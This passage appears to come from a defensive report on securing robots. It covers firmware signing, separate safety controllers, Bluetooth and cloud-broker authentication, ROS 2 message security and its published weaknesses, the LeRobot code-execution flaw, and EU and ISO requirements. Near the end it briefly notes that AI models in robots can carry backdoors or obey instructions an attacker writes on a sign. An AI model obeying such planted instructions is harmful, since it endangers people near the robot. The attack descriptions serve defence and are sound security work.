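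Start-up firmware is easier to repair if the manufacturer can update it, but the repair may still be slow. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's and Anthropic's AI models separately found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server start-up firmware. An attacker could use the flaw to bypass secure boot. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

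A robot manufacturer could write down the rules that its start-up code must follow, for example that nothing may change firmware between the check and the start. This takes little effort, and Anthropic's tests on known logic bugs suggest it would help an AI model find flaws in the code. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of 21 bugs by reviewing the code, and 20 when the researchers stated the rule that each bug broke. The manufacturer should expect a smaller gain, because the researchers already knew which rule to state, and the bugs were in database, image and compression software.

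A root of trust can also fail if attackers learn to forge the signatures it checks. After the US National Security Agency's December warning, designers have to plan for this in any robot that may still be working in 2036. If the built-in code supports only one signature method and someone breaks that method, an attacker could forge updates that the robot would accept, and the manufacturer could not fix this with an update.

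Designers can reduce this risk by building in two signature methods that rely on different mathematics and requiring a valid signature from each, so that an attacker would have to break both. Accepting either signature would be worse than using a single method, because an attacker would only have to break the weaker one. Encryption in the later programs is easier to replace if the robot has enough spare memory and processing power. ABI Research reports that Caliptra 2.1, released in October 2025, already includes circuits for two standards meant to resist quantum computers. In the stronger version of one standard, a signature takes up more than 4 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common current method. That makes little difference to a humanoid's main computer but may be a problem for a small motor controller.

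### Keeping the safety controller separate

If any of these protections fails, a safety controller can still protect people near the robot. It is a small separate processor that enforces the emergency stop and the limits on force and speed. It reads the joint sensors and motor currents directly and can cut motor power regardless of what the main computer commands. It can also enforce limits on an AI model's commands. It has no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so someone who hijacks the networked computer has few ways to attack the controller.

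The G1 lacked this separation for at least some of its safety checks. Its walking program ran on the same computer as its Bluetooth, cloud and update programs. The education version's second computer is for developers, so it doesn't separate the radios from the motors. The Hacker News reported that Laflamme's Bluetooth attack gained root access on the computer that moves the robot. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

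When safety and networking share a processor, an attacker with root access can stop the safety program, alter its memory, or start so many other tasks that the program reacts too late. An ordinary crash could cause similar problems. The G1's walking program alone used about one and a half of the processor's eight cores, so a fault elsewhere on that computer could affect how the robot moves.

A separate safety processor isn't enough if the main computer can change its settings, as Apa's 2017 attack on Universal Robots' software showed. The networked computer should be able to tighten a limit at any time, but loosening one should require a person at the robot, perhaps with a physical key. The safety processor also has to check the signature on its own firmware, or an attacker could use the main computer to replace the program that enforces the limits.

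Designers also have to decide what a safe stop is, because cutting the power can cause an injury. If HOBOT's window cleaner loses suction, it may fall on someone, so its safety controller should stop the wheels and keep the suction on. A humanoid collapses without power. Its motor controllers could make the joints resist movement so it sinks more slowly, but a balanced crouch needs the walking software, which the attacker may control. For a heavy robot, the designer may have to accept some risk of a fall and rely on keeping people at a distance.

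The Hypershell exoskeleton's two motor controllers are separate from its main board, which would make them a natural place for a fixed limit on force. Testers reading the code found a possible conversion error that could turn a small negative motor value into a large positive one, but they didn't confirm it on a device. A limit in the motor controllers could catch such a value whether it came from an attacker or a programming mistake.

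The emergency stop needs some protection from strangers. On Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could trigger it without logging in, which could leave a police robot stranded during an operation. A button on the robot's body should always work for anyone, but the robot should accept a stop command sent by radio only from a remote control it can authenticate.

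### Price, repair and owners' own software

Extra chips add to the price, which matters more for a window-cleaning robot than for a $20,000 humanoid. But the G1's processor already supports a trusted execution environment, an area kept apart from the main operating system, although Mayoral-Vilches found its security boundaries poorly documented. Much of the remaining cost is labor, such as giving each robot its own key on the production line, testing failed updates, and guarding the signing key for as long as the robots are in use. The manufacturer also needs a secure backup of that key, because it can't update any of its robots if it loses the only copy.

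A more serious objection is that security measures can prevent repair. If a robot accepts only parts that the manufacturer has approved electronically, an independent workshop can't replace a broken motor controller, and nobody can once the company closes. Few of the protections described here require that restriction. A manufacturer can let anyone replace motors, batteries and sensors, and require authorisation only for parts that hold keys or enforce safety limits. It should also let independent workshops obtain that authorisation.

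Some owners want to run their own software, and a security flaw may be their only way to do it. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) reports that an earlier flaw led to an unofficial developer kit, which gave free access to expensive features of Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Owners who used the kit had a reason to avoid the update that would fix the flaw.

Locking a robot can also shield the manufacturer from scrutiny by its customers. The G1's encrypted configuration files and its defences against debugging make it harder for an owner to find out what data the robot sends to Unitree, or to stop it being sent. Mayoral-Vilches praises these measures as excellent engineering in one chapter and condemns them in the next as obstacles to switching off surveillance. Both judgements are reasonable, because the measures keep out owners as well as attackers.

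A manufacturer can avoid much of this conflict by signing its firmware without encrypting it. Anyone could then read the software and look for flaws, but the robot would still refuse an altered version. Attackers could read it too, although Unitree's encryption did not stop them from reading its firmware.

For owners who want to change the software, the robot could have an unlocking switch inside its case. Using the switch would erase the robot's cloud key and stored personal data. The robot would then accept software signed with the owner's key and show a warning at every start, while the safety controller stayed locked. Owners could secure the robot themselves without hacking it, and keep fixing flaws after the manufacturer stopped supporting it. Someone who got hold of the robot could misuse the switch, so a company that puts robots in public places should be able to disable the switch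 permanently.

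## Designing the software, network and cloud service

A robot that runs only signed firmware can still accept commands from unauthorised people. In most of the published tests, attackers used connections that the manufacturer had built for customers, support staff or the robot's own programs. Each connection needs authentication and authorisation, and a missing check is usually easy to find.

### Five connections

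| Connection | Secure design | Common shortcut | Sign that reveals the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup | Opens only after someone presses a button on the robot, and uses a code unique to that robot | Any phone in range can connect, or every robot has the same key | A phone that has never been paired can send a command |
| Local network services | Only the services that customers need, each with a login | A debugging service left running | A scan from a laptop on the same network finds a service that answers without a login |
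| Messages inside the robot | Each program has an identity and a list of permitted messages | Any device on the network can send anything | A laptop on the robot's network can list its topics |
| Phone app | Holds only the user's own login, and the server decides what that user may do | Company passwords stored in the app | A text search of the downloaded app finds them |
| Cloud broker | Each robot has its own login, limited to its own channels | One login for the fleet, or logins without limits | One test robot's login receives another's data |

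A secure Bluetooth setup could work like this:

1. The owner presses a button on the robot, which opens setup for five minutes.
2. The owner types a random six-digit code from the robot's label into the app. The phone and robot use the code to agree on a fresh encryption key, without sending the code itself.
3. After five wrong codes, the robot closes setup until someone presses the button again. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 200,000 chance each time.
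4. The app sends the Wi-Fi name and password. A small program without root access checks them and passes them on purely as data, so the robot never runs them as commands.
5. The robot remembers the phone and closes setup. Each later command carries a number that the robot accepts only once, so an attacker can't record a command and replay it.

HOBOT's window cleaner did almost none of this. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it even accepted the same recorded command repeatedly. Hypershell's exoskeleton had a pairing secret, but the company's server gave any logged-in user the secret for any exoskeleton they asked about. Someone nearby could work out which exoskeleton to ask about, because its ID could be derived from its Bluetooth address.

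A password stored in a phone app isn't secret, and disguising the app's code only slows down someone looking for the password. The robot also has to check whatever the app sends, because the user may have altered the app or its stored data, as in one of the attacks on Unitree's Go2.

### Three robots and one stolen login

Suppose a manufacturer has three robots, A, B and C, connected to its message broker. A thief opens robot A and copies its login. The damage depends on how the manufacturer set up the broker, and the setup matters more in a larger fleet. The table also shows the result for 267 robots, the number of Hookii mowers that testers found connected.

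| Broker design | Robots the thief can reach | Reach in a fleet of 267 | Robots that need a new login afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots share one login | A, B and C | 267 | All of them |
| Each robot has its own login, with broad permissions | A, B and C | 267 | Only A |
| Each robot has its own login, limited to that robot | A | 1 | Only A |

Hookii used the first design. Shark's vacuums and DJI's Romo used the second, which is easy to mistake for secure because every robot or user has a separate login. Separate logins help after a theft because the manufacturer can cancel the stolen one without disturbing the others. With a shared login, the manufacturer must either cut off the whole fleet or keep the stolen login working until the last robot has updated.

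The broker can enforce the third design by letting each robot use only the channels that contain its own identity. The broker has to take that identity from the robot's verified certificate, not from a serial number in the message, because the thief can type in B's serial number.

Permissions can be narrower still, because a robot has to send its status and receive commands but has no reason to send commands through the broker. Without permission to send them, the thief could read the commands sent to A and fake A's battery level, but couldn't drive it. Only the owner's account should be able to send commands, and the server should check who owns the robot each time it receives one. When the owner sells the robot, a reset should end their access.

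These limits wouldn't have protected Hookii, because the testers also logged in to the broker's administrator account with its default password, and an administrator can reach all 267 mowers under any of the three designs. The company's database was also open to the internet without a firewall. Administration pages and databases should therefore accept connections only from the manufacturer's own network, and nobody should be able to put a server into service with its default password.

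*ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes a system for controlling robots over the internet that includes some of these protections. The server checks each client's unique token before exchanging any other data, then relays only the messages that the operator listed in advance. But this list doesn't by itself determine which user may control which robot, so a fleet would still need ownership checks.

### How ROS 2 protects messages inside the robot

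ROS 2 can apply the same idea to the programs inside a robot, such as a camera program, a planner and a walking program. DDS-Security, an extension of the DDS messaging standard, provides the protection, and a set of tools called SROS2 creates the files it needs.

1. The manufacturer creates a certificate authority, a pair of keys whose private half signs everything else.
2. Each program gets an identity, which consists of its own private key and a certificate signed by the authority.
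3. The manufacturer lists the messages that each program may send and receive, and the authority signs the list. The camera program may publish images, for example, but not walking commands. Another signed file sets rules for the whole system, such as whether to admit programs that have no identity.
4. When the camera program and the planner start, each checks the other's certificate and permissions.
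5. They agree on a secret during this check and use it to encrypt their messages.

ROS 2's *Setting access controls* gives an example of a permissions list that denies everything it doesn't name. If the camera program's list only allows it to send pictures, an attacker who takes over the program can send false pictures but can't order the robot to walk. The attacker can't extend the list either, because it is signed. In the exercise in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, adding a blank line to a signed list invalidates the signature, and the program doesn't start.

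The authority's private key needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can create new identities and permissions. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the manufacturer can keep it offline. ROS 2's design documents advise removing it before copying the other files to a robot.

A manufacturer can create one certificate authority for each robot or share one across the fleet. Sharing is convenient if the robots work together, but robot B may then trust a key stolen from robot A. The authority's certificate in the ROS 2 tutorial is valid for ten years, so a stolen key could remain useful for years unless someone cancels it.

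### Published weaknesses and what has changed

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues reported four weaknesses in Secure ROS 2 (*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*). They built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and used software to search it for states that broke the security rules. They assumed that the attacker already controlled one robot in a team and had its valid certificates.

| Weakness | What the attacker could do | What has changed |
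|---|---|---|
| An old permission list still has a valid signature | A simulated cleaning robot kept its access to doors from an earlier job and shut them on other robots | ROS 2 can now use lists of cancelled certificates |
| Permissions load only when a program starts | A robot that refused to restart sent false positions for another robot, which crashed in the simulation | A 2024 version of DDS-Security supports changes to access rights |
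| By default, some traffic was signed but not encrypted | A robot could track the others around a simulated clinic | Developers had written patches by 2022 but had not added them to the main version |
| Permission lists in official examples named other programs' rights | A robot could read those rights in its own file | System owners have to write shorter lists |

The team repeated the first three attacks with three small wheeled robots doing a warehouse task. False position data made robots drive into walls and each other when their own obstacle avoidance was off. When it was on, the robot under attack stopped working because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders.

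The paper's abstract states that the latest version of SROS2 includes the suggested mitigation. According to the body of the paper, however, ROS 2's maintainers had updated a test version with instructions for cancelling certificates by hand, but a complete, automatic solution didn't exist. *From bits to atoms* repeats the abstract's stronger claim that the maintainers mitigated the flaws.

Support has improved since then. Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* describes how the Humble release added lists of cancelled certificates. This only partly fixes the problem of old permission lists, because whenever permissions change, the manufacturer has to issue a new certificate, cancel the old one and send the updated cancellation list to every robot. OMG, which publishes the DDS standards, added support for cancelled certificates and changes to access rights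 in DDS-Security 1.2, but this protects a robot only once its DDS software implements the standard. RTI, which sells a commercial version of DDS, has at least started, and its *Previous Releases* lists enforcement of permission expiry among the features of version 7.6.0.

Researchers have also found mistakes in the DDS software itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-24010*, some DDS products checked the signatures on permission lists incorrectly, so an attacker with an ordinary valid certificate could take full control of the system. ROS 2's tools normally create one authority for both identities and permissions, and using two would probably have made this attack harder. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) still lists one widely used DDS package as "Needs evaluation", so its users can't tell from that page whether they are affected. A smaller flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-24807*, let the same package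 accept permissions from an authority whose certificate had expired, but its developers have fixed it.

### Stealing the keys

An attacker who can steal a program's identity doesn't have to break the encryption. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a small self-driving test vehicle in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*. They made a tampered copy of the ROS 2 security tools, like one a dishonest distributor might offer. The tools seemed to work normally but sent each new set of keys to the attacker's computer.

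Before the theft, the attacker's computer could join the network but couldn't see any protected topics. With the stolen keys, it passed as a legitimate program on the vehicle. The researchers then sent false messages 60 times a second, enough to drown out the real ones. The false messages made the vehicle brake on a clear road, speed up and crash, turn off its route, and drive past a stop sign.

The attack is hard to carry out because someone has to install the tampered tools and then use them to create keys. In this test, the attacker also had a computer on the vehicle's private network. But attackers can compromise distributors. Sakib and colleagues cite a 2019 break-in at the service that builds official ROS packages, after which the maintainers replaced their signing key.

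Keeping the authority's key off the robot wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the tampered tools ran on the computer that created the keys. The manufacturer needs to install those tools from the official source, check their signatures, and use a computer with as little network access as possible. If a key leaks, the manufacturer should cancel it and issue a new identity.

Sakib and colleagues also suggest that each program should reject physically implausible values, but they didn't test this. A simple range check would probably miss their stop-sign attack, which reported the sign as 5 metres away when it was much closer, because 5 metres is a plausible distance. A program that compared each reading with the previous one might detect the sudden jump.

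### Why robots ship with these protections off

ROS 2 leaves all these protections off by default. Even when a developer turns them on, a program with missing or faulty security files will still start without protection unless the developer also chooses strict enforcement, according to the ROS 2 documentation. A team could therefore believe its robot is secure when one program never loaded its certificate. The factory test should include a program with a deliberately broken certificate, to confirm that the robot refuses to run it.

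Developers also have practical reasons to leave the protections off. The protections require separate files for every program, and a mistake in one file can stop the robot from working. Sakib and colleagues write that this complexity has discouraged adoption, and cite studies in which developers turned the protections off because of message delays. The delay matters most in legged robots, whose balance corrections may be only a millisecond apart.

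None of these sources counts how many robots ship without the protections. The G1 and Go2 show that at least some popular ones do.

A manufacturer can protect some messages more than others. In 2020, the ROS 2 Security Working Group discussed encrypting or signing only part of a system. A robot could sign its walking commands, encrypt its video and sound, and leave less sensitive readings unprotected. The manufacturer should measure the delay that protection adds on the actual robot before ruling it out as too slow.

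It can also keep internal messages off the Wi-Fi network. Programs on one computer can communicate without using a network, and two computers inside a robot can use a separate cable. This would stop a visitor's laptop from reading the messages, but not a hijacked program already running inside the robot.

### Input checking and the LeRobot flaw

A program should treat everything it receives as possibly hostile, even when the sender has logged in. A flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot software, shows the risk. The software lets a robot send camera images to an AI model on a more powerful computer, which sends back movement commands. Both sides loaded the data they received in a format that can also contain program code. The connection had no authentication or encryption, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) notes that an attacker could run code on the robot's side as well as on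 the server.

The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LeRobot's developers had some warning of it. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, who published the details in April 2026, pointed out that the code contained comments to make a security scanner ignore the dangerous lines. Hugging Face had also created a safer format for AI models because of this problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another researcher had described the flaw to the team in December 2025. The team replied in January that the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten.

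Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool". That is a fair reason for rough code, but not for leaving a known flaw open while people connect the software to real robots. Version 0.6.0 even added a tool for running models on real robots.

The LeRobot team planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026, about seven months after the first report. SecureLayer7, a security company, describes a proposed fix using formats that can hold only data. But Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw or a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), last changed nine days after the release, lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm one, because the US record already had the same limit in April, before the release.

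Anyone using LeRobot should therefore check the code or test the new version, and keep the model server on a private network either way. A data-only format would stop the server from running an attacker's code. Without authentication, though, a stranger could still send the server false images, or pose as the server and send the robot bad movement commands.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs, which limits the damage when input checking fails. A model server needs the model and a graphics processor, but not the company's passwords or root access. The program that receives a Wi-Fi password needs only permission to change the network settings, but Unitree's had root access.

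### Knowing what is in the robot

A manufacturer that didn't know its robot included LeRobot 0.5.1 couldn't warn anyone about a flaw in it. Manufacturers need an inventory, often called a software bill of materials, that lists every component and version in each firmware release. When someone publishes a flaw, the manufacturer can search the inventory to find which releases contain the affected version.

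The Hookii mower ran Debian 11, Linux 5.10.110 and ROS 2 Humble. An inventory would list all three and, ideally, when support for each ends. Humble came out in 2022 with five years of support, so a mower sold in 2026 will probably still be in use after that support ends. The manufacturer then has to budget for an upgrade or plan to fix flaws itself.

The inventory should include each file's hash so the manufacturer can compare it with a hash from the official source. Names and versions alone won't reveal tampering, since the malicious copy of the ROS 2 tools that stole keys could have the same name and version as the real one. The inventory should also list AI models and any soft prompts, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in them without changing the ordinary software.

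An inventory can also raise false alarms. This flaw doesn't affect a robot that contains LeRobot but never starts its model server, so someone still has to check how the robot uses each component. Having fewer components reduces this work, and LeRobot 0.6.0 cut the number needed for a basic installation by about 40%. It also includes a file that specifies the exact versions used for development and testing, which is a good starting point for an inventory.

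### Open access for developers

Removing unauthenticated services can conflict with what some customers bought the robot to do. Owners of the education version of Unitree's Go2, for example, bought it to send it their own commands. By firmware 1.1.11, Unitree had changed the ordinary version to block the internal messages that one of Laflamme's attacks relied on. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) lists the education version as still affected on the same firmware, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10, and Laflamme expects it to remain affected.

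These owners do need access, but the flaw gives it to anyone on the robot's network, which in a university may include hundreds of students and visitors. The robot could accept a developer's programs and still refuse everyone else's.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave access open and tell owners to isolate the network | Existing programs keep working | One wrongly connected laptop or Wi-Fi setting exposes the robot |
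| Accept developer commands only through a cable | Simple, and blocks attacks over Wi-Fi | Awkward for a walking robot, unless it carries the developer's computer |
| Turn on developer access with a physical switch | Ordinary users stay protected | While the switch is on, anyone on the network can still get in |
| Give each developer's program its own certificate | The robot can tell developers from strangers and limit what each may do | Laboratories must manage certificates and change some existing programs |

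Certificates are the best long-term choice, combined with a switch that enables developer access. The ROS 2 Security Working Group raised the possibility of separate keys for manufacturers and users. The manufacturer could use its keys to protect updates and safety limits, and a laboratory could use its own to authorise its programs. A student's program might be allowed to set a walking speed, while only a researcher's could control individual joints.

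Requiring certificates adds work, especially for a teacher with 20 students and one lesson. Unitree could reduce that work with a setup tool that creates a certificate when someone plugs a laptop into the robot. It could also keep an open mode for older programs, as long as the owner has to switch it on at the robot and it turns off automatically after a few hours.

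## Meeting the laws and standards

Many of the protections described so far are becoming legal requirements in Europe. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report attacks on their products, and from December 2027 it will also govern how manufacturers design and support those products. It applies to every company that sells in the EU, including those in China or the United States. Technical standards are voluntary, but a customer can require one in a contract. A product that follows certain European standards is also legally presumed to comply.

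| Rule | Status | Robots it covers | Applies from | Main proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | EU law | Internet-connected robots with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile data | 1 August 2025 | Technical file and CE marking |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | EU law | Almost all connected robots, including those already sold | 11 September 2026 | Reports sent on time |
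| Machinery Regulation | EU law | Industrial arms, humanoids and mowers, but probably not household vacuums | 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, technical file and CE marking |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and support | EU law | Connected robots that the manufacturer puts on the market from that date | 11 December 2027 | Risk assessment, technical file and CE marking |
| ISO 10218:2025 and ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Voluntary standards | Industrial robots | Published in 2025 | Risk assessment and test records |
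| IEC 62443 | Voluntary standards | Industrial control systems and their parts | In use now | The company's own assessment or an outside certificate |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act covers hardware and software that connect to another device or a network, which includes almost any robot with an app. It excludes some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. It would therefore cover a standard robot dog sold to a factory, but not one custom-built for an army.

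The manufacturer's cloud service can count as part of the robot. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists three conditions: the processing happens remotely, the robot needs it for one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed. A message broker that carries a mower's commands would probably meet these conditions, at least for the parts the manufacturer wrote. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, servers that only distribute updates would not, although the Act separately requires secure updates. The Commission's guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding.

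Several of the duties that start in December 2027 would have applied directly to cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Duty | Case in which it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Sell no product with a known exploitable flaw, subject to the risk assessment | Unitree knew of the UniPwn flaws for months before it fixed them |
| Check components from other companies and report flaws to whoever maintains them | LeRobot's model server ran code from anyone who could reach it |
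| Have a disclosure policy, and a contact point that isn't only automated | Hypershell refused to accept vulnerability reports |
| Handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | Support for the Hookii mower's version of ROS 2 ends in 2027 |
| Keep each security update available for at least ten years | Some owners keep their robots offline and update them late |

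The manufacturer also has to tell customers, before they buy, the month and year when support ends. Five years is the usual minimum, but the period has to reflect how long people will use the product. A humanoid that is expected to work for ten years therefore needs about ten years of support.

A flaw presumably counts as "known" if it appears in a public catalogue or if a researcher has reported it to the company. A manufacturer therefore takes a risk by turning researchers away, because an ignored email could later serve as evidence that it knew about the flaw.

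For most robots, the manufacturer assesses its own product. It documents the cybersecurity risks, prepares a technical file, signs a declaration that the product complies, adds the CE marking, and keeps the file for at least ten years in case a national authority asks for it. But a talking, internet-connected robot such as Eiliko would count as an "important" product if it is legally a toy, and would then need an outside assessor unless the manufacturer followed suitable European standards. The Commission's 2022 proposal placed robot controllers in a stricter class, but the final Act left them out, so a humanoid that can knock someone over may get less outside checking than a talking toy.

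Few of those European standards exist yet. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation. That standard sets out general principles for a product's whole life and leaves detailed requirements to later standards. A standard creates the presumption of compliance only once the EU lists it in its Official Journal. cyberresilienceact.eu gives 30 October 2027 as the deadline for the last general standards, six weeks before the design duties begin, so manufacturers can't sensibly wait for them.

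### Older robots and penalties

The design rules apply to each robot a company puts on the market, not to the model. A mower sold in 2025 doesn't have to meet them, but a new mower of the same model that enters the market in 2028 does. Orrick notes that the company needn't redesign the model if a risk assessment shows that the existing protection is adequate. That would be hard to show for a login that every mower shares.

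The design rules can cover an older robot if someone substantially modifies it after the rules start to apply, although Orrick says the entire product doesn't then have to comply. An ordinary security fix generally doesn't count as substantial, but giving a humanoid a new AI model might well. If it does, the company that made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties for at least the part it changed.

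The highest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. It applies to breaches of the main security requirements and of the manufacturer's design, support and reporting duties. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The Act's reporting duties start in 2026, but its article on fines does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether an authority could use these fines for a late report before then.

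### When a manufacturer has to report

Two kinds of event require a report: an actively exploited vulnerability, and a severe incident that affects the product's security.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

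The 24-hour and 72-hour periods both start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Following EU data protection guidance, the Commission interprets "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty after a prompt initial check. A single customer's complaint about a wandering mower therefore might not start these periods, but the manufacturer has to investigate it promptly.

These duties also cover products sold before the design rules start (Jones Day, 2026). The reporting article does not limit the duty to the support period, so a manufacturer may have to report an attack on a robot it no longer updates.

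A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's report doesn't meet that test, however serious the flaw. Publishing a working UniPwn attack would not by itself have triggered the duty to report, although the manufacturer could have reported the vulnerability voluntarily.

The definition of a severe incident is broader and includes events that could expose important data or functions, or let malicious code run on the product. In the early warning, the manufacturer must state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, which implies that accidents can count too. Sammy Azdoufal's access to thousands of Romo vacuums might therefore have been reportable even though he meant no harm. The outside client that downloaded data from Hookii's broker for 49 days would be a harder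 case, because the company would first have to identify the client.

### A Monday morning at a mower company

Suppose an Austrian company sells robot mowers in Austria, Germany and Italy. At 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, its engineers confirm that an intruder is using a stolen login to drive customers' mowers. On Tuesday the company cancels the login, and the following Monday it releases new firmware.

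| Deadline | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | A warning with steps that owners can take, such as switching the mower off | Affected owners, and all owners where appropriate |
| Tuesday 8 December, 9:00 | Early warning, listing the countries where the company knows the mower is on sale | Austria's designated computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
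| Thursday 10 December, 9:00 | Fuller notification: the product, the general nature of the flaw and attack, and what the company and owners can do | The same |
| Tuesday 22 December | Final report on the vulnerability: its severity, its effects, the fix and any available information about the attacker | The same |

The company files each report once, through ENISA's online platform. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the Austrian team then passes the information to its counterparts in Germany and Italy. The team can delay this in exceptional cases, for example if wider circulation would create a security risk.

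The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the final deadline as 14 days after a "corrective measure" is available, but the Act refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure". Cancelling the login on Tuesday is arguably a mitigating measure, which would make the report due on 22 December. Counting from the firmware release would make it due on 28 December. The cautious choice is to meet the earlier date and send more details when the firmware is ready.

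The intrusion may also count as a severe incident, because the attacker could control important functions. That would require a second final report, due one month after the fuller notification. If the attacker saw owners' names or maps of their gardens, the company may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR.

The Act requires the company to inform owners after it becomes aware of the attack, but sets no specific number of hours for doing so. If the company doesn't inform them in good time, the response teams can warn owners directly. The 24-hour deadline still applies at weekends and during holidays, so someone has to be available to do all this then.

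A Chinese manufacturer with no EU office would report in the country of its authorised EU representative. If it has none, it would report in the country of its main importer, or failing that its main distributor, or failing that the country where most of its users live. It should work out which country applies before an attack, since finding out could easily take half of the first day.

### The Machinery Regulation

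The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, deals with attacks that could make a machine dangerous. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. It argued that the requirements were unclear and that the technical standards would arrive too late.

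That request does not appear to have succeeded. The EU amended the regulation in 2026 to fit better with its AI Act, but a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment still gives the date as 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives the same date in its explanation of the AI changes, so manufacturers should plan for January 2027.

The section on "protection against corruption" requires several things of a robot:

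- Connecting another device to it must not create a dangerous situation.
- Software and data that affect safety must have protection against accidental and deliberate changes.
- The robot must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.
- It must keep evidence of every change to that software, including, as Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out, authorised ones.

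Another section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create danger. It also requires a log of later safety software versions and related changes, and the manufacturer must keep this log available for five years.

These rules would apply to the weakness that Lucas Apa demonstrated in 2017, when only a checksum protected the safety settings of Universal Robots' arms. A checksum would hardly count as protection against deliberate changes. A log would also help investigators tell, after an injury, whether someone had altered the speed limit. But an attacker with root access might erase a log on the main computer, so it is better kept on a separate safety controller.

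The regulation doesn't protect owners' privacy. An intruder who only watches a robot's camera creates no physical danger, so the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law cover such spying instead. There is also little detailed guidance on compliance yet. IBF Solutions, which advises on machine safety, notes industry complaints that delays to prEN 50742, the planned European standard on protection against corruption, make it hard to prepare in time.

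### ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including tools and fences. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where it affects safety. Companies have to consider whether an attack could endanger people and, if so, reduce that risk. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the US version.

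ISO 10218 doesn't explain how to secure a computer network. For that, companies can use IEC TS 63074, which deals with attacks on safety controls and draws on IEC 62443, a much larger set of standards for industrial systems. For an arm with adjustable safety limits, the work could go like this:

1. Using ISO 10218, the manufacturer identifies the danger that someone could raise the arm's speed limit and injure a worker.
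2. Using IEC TS 63074, it works out how an attacker could reach that setting. It also checks that the protection doesn't interfere with safety, since a login screen must never delay an emergency stop.
3. Using IEC 62443-4-2, it chooses technical protections for the arm, such as authentication and checks for altered software. IEC 62443-4-1 covers the development process, including how the company handles reported flaws.
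4. Using IEC 62443-3-2, the company that installs the arm divides the factory network into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an office laptop can't reach the arm directly.

IEC 62443 has four security levels, based partly on the attacker's skill and resources. Level 2 is meant to protect against deliberate attacks that use simple methods and general skills, and level 3 against sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems. AI agents weaken that distinction, because someone with general skills can now get specialist help from them cheaply. A manufacturer that chose level 2 because few people understood its robots should reconsider that choice.

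ISO 10218 doesn't cover most of the robots in the published tests. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and robots for medical, military or police use, which rules out the Hookii mower, the DJI Romo and a police force's robot dog. A humanoid in a factory is closer to its scope, but it needs different safety rules from a bolted-down arm because it falls over when its power is cut. ISO has started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

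ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected household devices, is a more useful starting point for consumer robots. It rules out default passwords shared by many devices and calls for a way to report flaws. It doesn't deal with the dangers of a moving machine, so the manufacturer also needs a safety assessment. None of these standards was written mainly for prompt injection or backdoors in AI models, so a manufacturer could meet all of them and still sell a robot that follows instructions an attacker has written on a sign.

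### Rules in the United States

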